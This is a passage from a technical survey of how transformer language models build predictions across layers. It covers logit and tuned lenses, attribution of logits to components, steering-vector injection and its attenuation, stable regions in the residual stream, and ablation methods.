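$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates layer $\ell$'s directions into those of the final layer. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, starting from no correction, to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The trained lens had much less bias and predicted text better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also took the directions that most influenced the lens and erased them from the model's residual stream. These directions tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's output too.

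A lens trained on one model also works well on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and it did almost as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is useful for studying edits, because one can use the same lens before and after the edit. Retraining the lens on the edited model could hide part of the change.

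A drawback of this correction is that the lens learns whatever helps it match the final output, which can include steps that the model itself takes only in later layers. In the earliest layers, the stream holds little more than the current token, but a linear map can still learn that "Angeles" usually comes after "Los". A correct prediction from an early layer therefore shows that the state contains enough information to make the prediction, but the model may not have made it yet.

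### Dividing a logit among components

The direct effect from the previous section can also serve as an accounting method. If one holds the scale of the final normalization fixed, the logit of token $t$ is an exact sum (up to a constant offset):

$$z_t = r_t\cdot x_0 + \sum_{\ell} \left(r_t\cdot a_\ell + r_t\cdot m_\ell\right).$$

Each attention write $a_\ell$ splits further into contributions from its heads, and each feed-forward write $m_\ell$ into contributions from its units, where unit $i$ adds $f(x\cdot k_i)\,(r_t\cdot v_i)$ to the logit of token $t$. Researchers call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

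A contribution to one logit doesn't fix the change in probability, because the other logits change too. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, therefore score a write $v$ by how much it raises the log-probability of the token when added to the stream $h$ that is already there:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(t \mid h + v) - \log p(t \mid h).$$

For a feed-forward write, $h$ includes the attention write from the same block.

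In one of their examples, a write's effect on the token distribution depends on what is already in the stream. The vocabulary has four tokens, and the stream gives them scores of 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the first token has a probability of 0.44. One write adds 5, 4, 1 and 1 to the scores, and another adds 5, 1, 1 and 4. Either write alone would give the first token a probability of 0.71. Added to the stream, the first write raises that probability only to 0.73, because it also adds 4 to the second token, which was tied with the first. The second write raises it to 0.93, because it adds that 4 to the fourth token, which had a much lower score.

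The score also depends on the answer's probability before the write. Suppose a write raises "Paris" by 2 logits relative to "Rome", the only other candidate. If "Paris" starts 2 logits behind, its probability goes from 0.12 to 0.50 and the write scores 1.43. If "Paris" starts 2 logits ahead, its probability goes from 0.88 to 0.98 and the write scores only 0.11. Direct logit attribution gives the write a value of 2 in both cases. An edit in an early layer can therefore change a later component's score even if that component's write is unchanged.

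To test the score, Yu and Ananiadou used it to choose ten feed-forward units in Llama-7B for each of 3,141 factual questions, set those units to zero, and ran the model again. The average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. Choosing units by the token's log-probability under each unit's write alone lowered it to 10.8%, so taking the stream into account helped only a little. Choosing the ten units with the strongest activations did not lower it (22.9%), which suggests that activation strength is a poor guide to whether a unit matters for a particular token.

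Both kinds of score count only the direct effect. A unit in block 5 that matters because it activates a unit in block 25 may get no credit. In his 12-layer model, Oskin found that direct attribution assigns about twice as much credit to the upper half of the layers as to the lower half. Yet removing the top 16 contributors in the upper half changed the prediction in 32% of cases, compared with 29% for the lower half.

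### What individual writes promote

In 2022, Geva and other colleagues followed up their work on feed-forward memories by projecting the write columns onto the vocabulary. They argued that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, or groups of related tokens. The top tokens in such a projection are often easy to interpret. Yu and Ananiadou suggest this is because, with tens of thousands of tokens competing in the softmax, a write mostly raises the probability of the few tokens it boosts most. They also point out that a unit with a negative activation pushes its top tokens down instead.

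Oskin's September 2026 work keeps the idea of groups but changes how to find them. In gated feed-forward layers, which most current models use, nearly half of the components that carried a prediction had negative activations, so a list of the top tokens in their write columns would be misleading. Even in his ungated model, reading a write column alone narrowed the component's contribution only to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because the contribution depends just as much on when the component fires.

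So he named components based on their behaviour. Over 1.5 million predictions, he recorded which tokens each component helped to produce and checked whether those tokens belonged together more than random tokens of similar frequency. Just under half of the model's components passed this test. Their tokens mostly formed grammatical groups, such as negated auxiliary verbs, first names, or words that open a sentence, rather than topics. These groups were concentrated in the last layers. He had enough data to describe only 1% or 2% of the feed-forward units in the first layers, compared with 95% in the last.

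These writes rarely single out the final answer. Oskin compared each contributing write with the direction needed at the readout and found a typical cosine of 0.07, where 1 is perfect alignment. Their sum reached 0.45. An edit to one unit therefore usually promotes a class of tokens, and whether a particular token ranks first depends on the other writes.

Attention and feed-forward layers can supply different parts of an answer. Yu and Ananiadou saw this in a 16-layer model completing "The capital of France is". "Paris" and "London" had similar scores until the last few layers, where attention layers put "Paris" ahead by carrying information from the position of "France". Feed-forward layers produced most of the lead of "Paris" over "Bordeaux". Attention seems to have supplied the connection to France, and the feed-forward layers seem to have supplied something like "a capital city". If so,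 a feed-forward edit that promotes capitals in general would do little to favor "Paris" over "London". This is one prompt in one small model, and the split may differ for other facts.

### How earlier writes activate later units

Yu and Ananiadou use "value neurons" for units that add directly to the answer, and "query neurons" for units that help activate the value neurons. To find the query neurons for a feed-forward unit with read row $k_i$, they take the dot product of $k_i$ with every earlier write in the stream. The larger the product, the more that write helped the unit fire.

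In Llama-7B and GPT2-large, attention outputs in the middle and upper layers did most to activate the important feed-forward units near the top. Feed-forward units in the lower and middle layers did most to activate those attention components. Changing 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons was enough to affect the answer strongly. An edit to a lower feed-forward layer may therefore affect the predicted token only indirectly, by changing a unit that activates an attention head, which then activates a later feed-forward unit.

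Yu and Ananiadou's method is weaker for the attention link in this chain, because a single dot product cannot capture changes to both a head's pattern and its value path. In the France example, they fixed the attention weights of one late layer and removed earlier writes at "France" one at a time. The original token embedding mattered far more than any other write. When they also let the weights change, almost every earlier write mattered. Most earlier writes may therefore have affected the attention pattern more than the content the head carried.

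### Large contributions that cancel

A model's components cancel much of each other's contribution to the final logit. Across 18 models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. At that ratio, if the net is 10 logits, the components that support the token add 80 and the others subtract 70.

Cancellation between positive and negative contributions affects how many components seem to be responsible for a prediction. Oskin's main model has 46,080 components, counting each feed-forward unit and each channel of an attention head separately, and 53 of them were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution. Reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution, which ignores signs, took 23,971. Neither count measures how many components one would have to edit to change the prediction.

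Counting whole heads instead of channels reduces the 53 components to 24 and raises attention's share of them from 27% to 45%. Two studies comparing attention and feed-forward layers can therefore get different results just because they use different units.

Cancellation also means that a small edit can have a large direct effect. With the invented numbers above, strengthening all the supporting contributions by 5% adds 4 logits, or 40% of the net, if nothing else changes. The opposing contributions would have to grow by almost 6% to cancel this gain. Experiments are needed to show whether later layers respond that way, because the accounting describes a single run of the intact model.

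To find out whether the opposing writes serve to suppress rival answers, Oskin compared pairs of positions that had the same last four tokens but different predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token's net contribution was still positive. It lost because the components supporting the winning token contributed more, by a median of three to five logits. He found no components that specifically suppressed the losing token, and the writes against it looked like those against any other token. He attributes most of the cancellation to general maintenance of a crowded residual stream, which is plausible but harder to verify than the measured contributions.

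Training can make the cancellation much larger with little loss of quality. An earlier paper on models of the same size, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), added a training penalty that forced every layer's state to point towards the final prediction under the logit lens. Six of the fifteen runs produced usable models, which predicted text nearly as well as normal ones. But their feed-forward layers contributed an average of +9,103 to the answer before the final normalization scaled it down, compared with +255 in the normal models, while attention contributed −8,113. Two models with very similar outputs can therefore respond quite differently to the same percentage change in an attention layer.

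### Does the prediction change gradually?

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's predictions tend to improve with each layer and converge smoothly on the final distribution, which fits the idea of gradual refinement. In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed a more structured, four-stage account, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarizes. Early layers first turn tokens into larger units (detokenization) and then build features of the text. Later layers combine those features into candidate next tokens, and the final layers suppress irrelevant features to settle the prediction.

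Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, propose dividing the layers into three phases instead. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they took the directions in which the lens makes its strongest corrections and measured how similar these are to the next layer's. The similarity rises at first, stays nearly level through the middle layers, and falls near the top.

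| Phase | Average share of depth | Tuned lens ranks the final token first | Logit lens ranks the final token first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding: many candidates enter the stream | 20% | Rises from 20% to 35% of positions | About 1% |
| Hoisting: one candidate pulls ahead | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| Convergence: the winner becomes readable | 21% | Continues to rise | 30% to 50% |

Larger models add layers mostly in the middle phase, while the first and last phases stay about the same length. Feed-forward and attention writes have similar lengths in the middle, but feed-forward writes dominate at the end. Lombardo and colleagues agree with Lad and colleagues that the last layers settle the prediction, but they find plausible candidates in the stream much earlier.

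The number three may partly reflect the procedure, which looks for one boundary in each half of the model and so returns three phases whenever the curve has a single broad hump. The early candidates come from a trained lens, which can produce simple predictions of its own from the current token. Lombardo and colleagues ran no interventions, so the names of the phases describe patterns in the readings rather than tested functions of the layers.

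The gap between the last two columns shows that much of the information needed to guess the token is present by the middle of the model, but the model's own readout can use very little of it there. Oskin found the same late change in his 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Under the logit lens, the model's final prediction became the top choice for good at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only at the last layer. The results of Lombardo and colleagues suggest that this also happens in larger models.

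Other measures change more gradually across layers. Yu and Ananiadou found that the average log-probability of the next token rose through all 16 layers of their model, and fastest in the lower layers. A token that climbs from rank 40,000 to rank 50 gains a lot of log-probability but is still far from being the top choice. Averaging over positions can also hide sudden changes. If every position switches abruptly to its final answer but at a different layer, the average still rises smoothly. The evidence is therefore consistent with usable information accumulating slowly and the top token changing late, often suddenly.

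The late change comes mostly from feed-forward layers. Oskin passed each layer's output through the final readout and measured its angle to the model's final logits, where 0° means perfect agreement and 90° means none. Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. Feed-forward outputs were around 85° through most of the model and reached about 55° at the top. The last feed-forward layer alone supplied about a third of the final logit, while all the attention layers together added almost nothing. A layer's output can separate two tokens without contributing much to the average prediction, so these results are consistent with the France example, where attention determined the choice between two capitals.

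One possible reason attention avoids the readout directions is that a head averages vectors from several positions, each with its own next token to predict. If those vectors pointed towards the readout, the head would mix the predictions. Oskin tested this by applying a 10° turn towards the readout to the vectors that heads carry. This did 64 times as much damage to the model's predictions as a random turn of the same size. When each position kept its own turned vector, with no averaging over positions, the ratio fell to 1.05. An edit that puts a readout direction into the value path may therefore disrupt predictions in a way that the same direction in a late feed-forward write would not.

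An answer that first appears in the token distribution at a late layer could already have been in the residual stream, in a direction the readout did not detect. To test this, Oskin fitted the single rotation that best maps the states at layer 8 to those at layer 11. It explained only 38% of the change. The residual stream vector also grew to 1.74 times its length, which a rotation cannot cause. He concludes that late layers write the answer rather than rotate existing content towards the readout. Their output still depends on their input, so a change in the middle of the model can affect the answer even if no part of that change points towards a token.

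### What later layers can use

The readout depends only on the stream's projection onto the tokens' readout directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes from this that output-based measures underestimate the computation in all other directions. A logit lens reading therefore shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the layer being read. It can miss a change that later layers turn into a different answer, or show a strong preference for "Rome" that later layers erase.

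Oskin shows that the choice of readout affects how well links between components can be detected. He took pairs in which one component supplies part of another's input, and compared the tokens that the first writes with the tokens that the second responds to. When he described the first component through the final readout, the correlation was −0.02, or almost none. He then built a table of what each token looks like at a given layer, by placing the token in many contexts and averaging the vectors that the feed-forward layer reads. With this table the correlation was 0.28, which is modest but better than a random control in 76% of cases.

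The product of Jacobians from the previous section gives another way to read a middle layer. Multiplying it by the readout direction for "Rome" gives a vector whose dot product with a small change to the stream estimates the resulting change in that logit. The logit lens keeps only the identity matrices in the product, so it misses directions that are orthogonal to this readout direction but cause later layers to write towards it.

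A trained lens and a Jacobian are both linear maps, but the lens captures which states tend to come before which outputs, while the Jacobian describes what a small change to a state would cause. The Jacobian is therefore better for predicting the effect of a small edit. For single layers, Oskin compared the average Jacobian with the best linear prediction of the layer's write from its input. The cosine between the two maps was only 0.44 on real states but 0.98 on normally distributed artificial states with the same mean and covariance, so the difference comes from the shape of the real data's distribution.

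## Adding a vector and following it through later layers

A researcher can test how later layers respond to an edit by adding a vector $w$ of known direction and length to the residual stream at one depth. The researcher then computes the difference $D_\ell$ between the edited and intact streams at each later layer, to see how much of the difference still points along $w$ and how much comes from changes in what later layers write. Most of these experiments add the vector between two blocks, so the results apply to both attention and feed-forward edits that change the stream by a similar vector at similar positions.

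Such an experiment needs controls for length, direction and position. The stream usually gets longer with depth. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, correct for this by multiplying a unit vector by the median length of the stream at the layer where they add it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, keep the stream's length constant and turn it towards the new direction:

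$$\tilde x = \cos(\alpha)\,x + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is a unit vector at right angles to the stream $x$ and $\alpha$ is the angle of the turn.

The simplest control for direction is a random vector. But real streams vary much more along some directions than others, so a random vector differs from a concept vector statistically as well as in meaning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also average 30 differences between the streams of unrelated prompts, which gives a vector that is statistically similar to a concept vector but doesn't represent a concept. To control for position, one can add the vector at some tokens and look for changes at the others, since only attention can carry changes between tokens.

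### Survival and spill

Oskin used this design in his 12-layer model, whose layers he numbers from 0 to 11. Immediately before a chosen layer, he added a vector at 10% of positions, with a tenth of the stream's median length at that depth. With $\Delta$ for the difference that arrives at the final normalization and $W$ for the set of written positions, he computed

$$\text{survival} = \cos(\Delta, w), \qquad \text{spill} = \frac{\mathrm{median}_{p\notin W}\lVert\Delta_p\rVert}{\mathrm{median}_{p\in W}\lVert\Delta_p\rVert}.$$

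Survival is measured at the positions where the vector was added. It is 1 if the change there still points exactly along the vector and 0 if the change has become perpendicular to it. Spill compares the typical change at positions where nothing was added with the typical change at positions where the vector was added.

A vector written before layer 2 had a survival of 0.11. For vectors written before layer 11, survival was between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction. Spill fell from 0.40 for vectors written at layer 0 to 0.04 at layer 11. Oskin had added nothing at nine in ten positions, so with a spill of 0.40, more than half of the total squared change would lie at those positions if every position changed by the median for its group, written or unwritten.

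He also followed a vector added before layer 3 through later layers. Its cosine with the difference was 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. Over the same layers, the share of the difference perpendicular to the vector rose from 0.45 to 0.97. This share follows from the cosine $c$, since it equals $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The perpendicular part grows as the downstream response accumulates.

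Little of the perpendicular change comes from the model rotating the whole stream from layer to layer and carrying the added vector along. Oskin fitted the best rotation between the streams at successive layers. The stream turned by 81° between layers 0 and 1, but by only 10° to 18° per layer after that. Three layers up, the difference between the streams with and without the added vector was closer to the original vector (0.70) than to the rotated one (0.60). After he removed the original direction from both the difference and the rotated vector, their alignment was only 0.065 to 0.11. Most of the perpendicular change is a response that none of his fitted maps predict.

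### Readout directions and private directions

The range from 0.33 to 0.81 comes from four kinds of direction. The first is a random direction, which Oskin calls private because nothing in the model has learned to read it. The second, a layer-native direction, is what a particular token typically looks like at that layer. The third, a working-state direction, is one along which the stream varies a lot after the part that the readout uses is removed. The fourth is a token's readout direction.

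Private directions survived best at every depth, though layer-native directions survived about as well. Working-state directions changed most at seven of the eight depths he tested. This fits his finding that the streams in the middle layers vary mainly within about 175 of the model's 768 dimensions. A random vector has only about 0.48 of its length inside that space ($\sqrt{175/768}$), so experiments with random vectors probably underestimate how much later layers transform a write that the model normally uses.

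Oskin measured the share of the final change that lay in the 64 directions along which the tokens' readout rows differ most, to see how much of the change could affect the output. A random change would have a share of 0.289. The changes from private, layer-native and working-state vectors stayed between 0.23 and 0.30 at every depth, so the model did not turn them towards the readout. The share for readout vectors, which point straight at a token's logit, rose from 0.27 when they were written early to 0.43 when they were written late, so they had no visible advantage when they entered near the bottom of the model.

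The very top of the network is also a poor place to add a vector, but for a different reason. Over the last layer, the survival of readout vectors dropped by 0.122, while the other kinds survived better than they had one layer earlier. Oskin interprets this as the last layer responding to content along readout directions and using it up.

To promote a token, a vector outside the readout directions needs a later component that reads it and writes towards that token. Oskin tested this by adding vectors at layer 8 and installing a unit at layer 10 to read the added vector and write an unrelated token's readout direction. The vector alone promoted the token by a factor of 1.1, and the unit alone had no effect (1.0), but together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

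Units that the model has learned can play the same role. One unit in layer 10 promotes the token "around". Oskin added a vector at layer 8 along that unit's read row, adjusted for the gain of the normalization in between. The unit's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around" rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32. When he zeroed the unit's write column and added the same vector, the token only rose from rank 981 to 869. Across twelve such units, an average of 86% of the promotion passed through the targeted unit. An added direction therefore has no effect on the output only if no later component reads it. Assuming that none does is reasonable for a small random vector but risky for the output of a real layer.

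### Do later layers remove the vector or bury it?

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vector for a word such as "trumpets" is the average stream for that word minus the average for a set of other words. They compared the edited and intact streams at each later layer. The cosine between the two returned towards 1, and the projection of their difference onto the added vector decayed. Hahami and colleagues call the decay exponential, without giving a rate, and conclude that the network actively attenuates the disturbance.

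Oskin instead describes the write as staying unchanged in the stream but becoming harder to see, because it makes up a smaller share of the whole and because the model's responses to it grow.

The decomposition that Hu and colleagues use for reworded prompts separates the two accounts. Applied to the added vector $w$, with $s$ again the perpendicular part, it gives

$$D = (1+q)\,w + s, \qquad \frac{\lVert D\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2, \qquad \cos(D,w) = \frac{1+q}{\sqrt{(1+q)^2+\rho^2}},$$

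with $\rho = \lVert s\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$. If the write simply persists, $q$ stays at zero while $\rho$ grows. If later layers cancel it, $q$ falls towards −1. A cosine of 0.25 fits both cases: with $q=0$ the whole difference is four times as long as the original vector, and with $q=-0.5$ it is twice as long. Survival alone cannot show whether any cancellation took place.

The cosine between the edited and intact streams cannot show whether later layers have removed the added vector either. Suppose the vector is half as long as the intact stream and perpendicular to it, which gives a cosine of 0.89. If later layers then make the intact stream ten times as long without changing the vector, the cosine rises to 0.999, which looks like recovery even though the vector is still fully present.

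| Measurement | If the write persists | If later layers cancel it | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the difference onto $w$, in units of $w$'s length | Stays near 1 | Falls towards 0 | Hahami and colleagues: falls |
| Cosine between the difference and $w$ | Falls as responses build up | Falls if other responses remain | Oskin: falls with distance |
| Length of the difference as a share of the stream | Falls if the stream grows faster | Falls | Hahami and colleagues tracked a relative, the length of the edited stream over that of the intact one |
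| Cosine between edited and intact streams | Nears 1 if the stream outgrows the difference | Nears 1 | Hahami and colleagues: nears 1 |

Only the first row separates the accounts, and it favours active attenuation. Dilution cannot reduce a raw projection, so some later layers in Llama must have written a component opposite to the added vector. Oskin's figures are consistent with this. Survival is computed from the difference between two runs, which removes any writes the runs share, so it can fall only if later layers wrote something different in each run. Those changes may be purely perpendicular to the added vector or may partly cancel it.

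The two models may also behave differently. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tends to point partly opposite to that of the layer just below it, with an average cosine of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart don't show this opposition. The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and appears only during pretraining. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, lack it, possibly because their design includes dropout. Oskin's model has the GPT-2 architecture, while Hahami and colleagues used a Llama model, so each account may be correct for its own model.

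Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's write, because two opposed writes in an unmodified run could have a common cause. The next layer adjusted its opposition roughly in proportion, and both attention and feed-forward layers contributed to this effect. The team used the next layer's Jacobian to identify a subspace in which that layer cancels the previous layer's write one for one, and a smaller subspace in which it reinforces the write. Whether an added vector shrinks or grows in the next layer should therefore depend on the vector's direction.

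Two other studies give the attenuation account weaker support. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that perturbed streams in Llama 3.1 8B quickly returned close to their original path, most reliably in the lower layers. But it measured the path in a low-dimensional projection, which can miss changes in the remaining directions. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that the length of a small perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. If those lengths refer to the stream before normalization, the shrinkage also requires cancellation.

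### Restoring a component that has been turned

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports an intervention that replaces content in the stream instead of adding to it, tested in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. At about an eighth of the model's depth, the intervention rotated the part of the stream that lies in a handful of directions. These were the directions along which different prompts vary most, excluding the prediction's own readout direction. The rotation turned this component by 101.7° on average, so it no longer pointed even roughly in its original direction.

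By the second-to-last layer, the component had returned to within 0.19° to 1.72° of its intact direction in the seven dense models, and to within 1.76° to 4.70° in the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights. With more varied prompts, the remaining angle in those three models was larger, up to about 30° in GPT-OSS 120B.

The study calls this repair, but a small angle, like a high cosine between streams, doesn't show that later layers removed the rotated part. If they write 40 times the component's original length in the original direction, the angle falls to 1.4° with the rotated part still in place. An angle of 0.19° would require them to write almost 300 times the original length, which seems a lot for dilution alone. A plausible mechanism between repair and dilution is that later layers could compute the right component again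 from the thousands of other directions the rotation left intact, without having to remove the wrong one.

The intervention had a much stronger effect when the study repeated a rotation at every generated token, at about 70% of the model's depth, which gave the model less opportunity to recover. The output then differed from the original at the first token for 64% of prompts.

### The trace that reaches other positions

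An edit may still matter after its projection at the edited position shrinks, because attention may already have carried its effects to other positions. Hahami and colleagues added a concept vector to one of five sentences at layer 2 and checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final position in each head. In layer 3, it was the altered sentence for all 32 heads in every trial. In layers 20 to 31, the share of heads for which this was true fell to an average of 37%, compared with 20% expected by chance.

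In a related task with ten sentences, the model had to name the altered one. Its accuracy reached 88% when the vector was added at layer 2, but was at or below chance when the vector was added at layer 11 or later. Hahami and colleagues partly attribute the late failures to attenuation, but this is doubtful because a late vector passes through fewer layers that could weaken it. More likely, too few layers remain to carry the signal to the final position and turn it into an answer. When they applied the logit lens after an early injection, accuracy on the five-sentence version rose from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

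They also used the same absolute strengths at every depth, which makes a vector added late weaker relative to the stream. Rubin and colleagues scaled their vectors to the stream's length and still found that accuracy fell steeply at later layers. OLMo 3 32B identified the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials when a vector four times the stream's length was added at layer 0, and in 37.7% when it was added at layer 6.

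A linear classifier trained on the final position's stream at layer 24 was more accurate than the model, at 99.1% for vectors added at layer 0. In networks with random weights, where the added vectors had eight times the norm of the stream, such a classifier identified which of nine sentences had been altered with 31.5% accuracy just after the list and 21.5% accuracy 256 tokens later, compared with about 11% when no vector was added. So information about an edit can persist at distant positions even when no later layer was trained to preserve it. A classifier cannot show whether the model uses that information.

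### Changes in direction and changes in length

An added vector usually changes both the direction and the length of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* compares the effects of changing each in the large part of the stream that lies outside the high-variance directions. Scrambling the direction of that part shifted the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Halving its length shifted the distribution by only 0.047 nats, about 60 times less. The comparison is uneven because a scrambled vector is roughly perpendicular to the original, which moves the stream almost three times as far as halving does.

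Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, matched the distances. For a chosen displacement $\delta$ and a stream $h$, they either rescaled the stream or turned it by the angle that moves it equally far:

$$h_{\text{length}} = \left(1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\lVert h\rVert}\right) h, \qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

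For a residual stream vector of length 20, a displacement of 5 either changes its length by 25% or rotates it by about 14°. These changes were applied at all positions in each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers.

At $\delta = 1$, turning the stream raised the model's loss by 0.368 and rescaling it raised the loss by 0.009, a ratio of about 43 when calculated from the unrounded values. At $\delta = 5$ the increases were 3.757 and 0.700, and at $\delta = 20$ the ratio was 1.4, presumably because the model's predictions were close to useless in both cases. Normalization explains much of the gap at small displacements, because it removes a pure change in length from the next layer's input. Making the stream 25% longer affects its later direction only because subsequent writes are then a fifth smaller relative to the stream.

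Turning the stream also moved it further from the intact stream than rescaling did. Both changes began with a displacement of 5 at layer 8. The turned stream was 35.9 away from the intact one at layer 15 and 123.8 away at the final layer, while the rescaled stream was 12.7 and 38.9 away. Vardhan and Teja kept adding changes up to layer 15, so the distances there combine new displacements with the model's response to earlier ones. Eight unrelated displacements of length 5 would add up to about 14 without any response, so the model seems to have amplified the turns a lot by layer 15 and the rescalings only a little. After layer 15, when no more changes were added, the two distances grew by similar factors, 3.4 for turning and 3.1 for rescaling.

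Attention accounts for part of the damage from turning. When Vardhan and Teja restored the original attention patterns, they recovered 28.4% of the loss from turning but only 15.2% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the outputs of the normalization layers recovered 13.7% of the loss from turning and 29.9% of the loss from rescaling. In both cases, most of the damage travelled by other routes.

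Subject-verb agreement showed the opposite pattern. On 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", the intact model scored the correct sentence higher 89.5% of the time. With a displacement of 5, turning lowered this only to 87.9%, while rescaling lowered it to 69.1%. The small effect of turning is odd, because turning by the same displacement had nearly doubled the model's loss on ordinary text. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length controls how intensively the model processes fine grammatical distinctions. They replicated their main findings in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model but found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm, as many current ones do.

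### Plateaus and stable regions

The output responds unevenly as an added vector gets longer. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the stream after the first layer in small steps from its state on one prompt to its state on another, and measured the output at each step. The output barely changed for much of the way, then changed sharply. They call the flat stretches stable regions. Models with random weights have none, and the boundaries between them become sharper with more training and larger model size. A path between two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of feed-forward units switch on or off along the way. The switching of individual units is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will change the output.

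The response to small changes can be linear even inside a stable region. In *Chaos in reason*, the length of the perturbation in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its starting length. The output changes slowly inside a region and much faster near a boundary, and the boundary cannot be detected from a gradient computed inside the region.

The size of the change needed to produce a given response in later layers depends on its direction. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the residual stream at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response crossed a threshold. They compared rotations towards one concept direction, such as gender or wealth, with rotations towards a mixture of two. If the response depended only on a quadratic measure of the change's size, weighted by direction, the crossing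 points would trace an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent $p$ of 2. They found an exponent of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random and high-variance directions. Mixtures of concepts therefore need a slightly larger push than single concepts.

They take this as evidence that models suppress noise while letting known features through. The difference is consistent across models but small. Under the formula, the displacement required along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions is $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times that required along either one, or 5% more at $p=2.3$.

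Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved the stream around a circle of fixed length, passed every point on it through a few layers, and measured how fast the output moved. The output moves slowly around a state from real text, so the layers bring nearby states closer together relative to the surroundings. It usually moves faster somewhere between two such states. Finlayson and colleagues call the slow zones attracting basins and attribute the correction mainly to feed-forward layers. In many of their tests, however, they removed all context except the token that marks the start of the text, so attention could contribute little.

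On this view, a steering vector works if it carries the stream into a neighbouring basin. In one example, moving the stream of Llama 3 8B Instruct into the refusal basin at only the first token of the reply made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. A wider test added a vector that turns English into Chinese at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the strength for each token that landed at the bottom of the next basin. On Wikipedia text, the top token was Chinese 69.1% of the time with this method, 68.1% with the best fixed strength, and 79.1% with the best possible strength for each token. On other web text, the figures were 77.9%, 74.8% and 82.4%. Basins are a useful guide to strength, but most of the effect comes from the vector itself.

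### Vectors that no layer would write

Whether these results carry over to edited layers depends on how closely an injected vector resembles a real write. Later layers treat artificial states differently from real ones. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial streams with the same mean and covariance as real streams. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the change in length over a few layers distinguished the two almost perfectly at the best layers. Real streams usually grew a little. At many layers the artificial ones shrank, which can only happen if the layers write vectors that partly oppose the existing stream. After more layers, the growth of the artificial streams approached that of real ones.

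Some of the attenuation in injection experiments may therefore be a reaction to unnatural input. Llama's layers could cancel part of an injected concept vector but not an equally long vector written by one of the model's own components. Very long vectors, such as those of Rubin and colleagues, also shrink everything else that a layer reads.

Researchers also tend to inject the same vector at every position they choose. The output of a real attention head or feed-forward unit varies with the text, and later layers are trained to process it together with everything else the same text produces. Scaling an existing output up or down mostly preserves this relationship, but editing the weights so that a layer returns a new vector breaks it. Injection experiments are therefore probably a better guide to new-vector edits than to scaling edits, at least if the new vector is similar in size to the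 injected one.

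## Removing or replacing a layer's output

A researcher can also remove or replace a vector that a component already writes to the stream. If the component writes $a$ and the researcher substitutes $\tilde a$, this is equivalent to adding $w = \tilde a - a$ to the stream. Unlike an injected concept vector, this $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so removal is the better guide to edits that weaken or disable part of a model. Removal experiments also led researchers to claim that language models repair themselves, but recent work disputes this.

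### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies with the prompt. Researchers usually average the results of resample ablation over several randomly chosen prompts.

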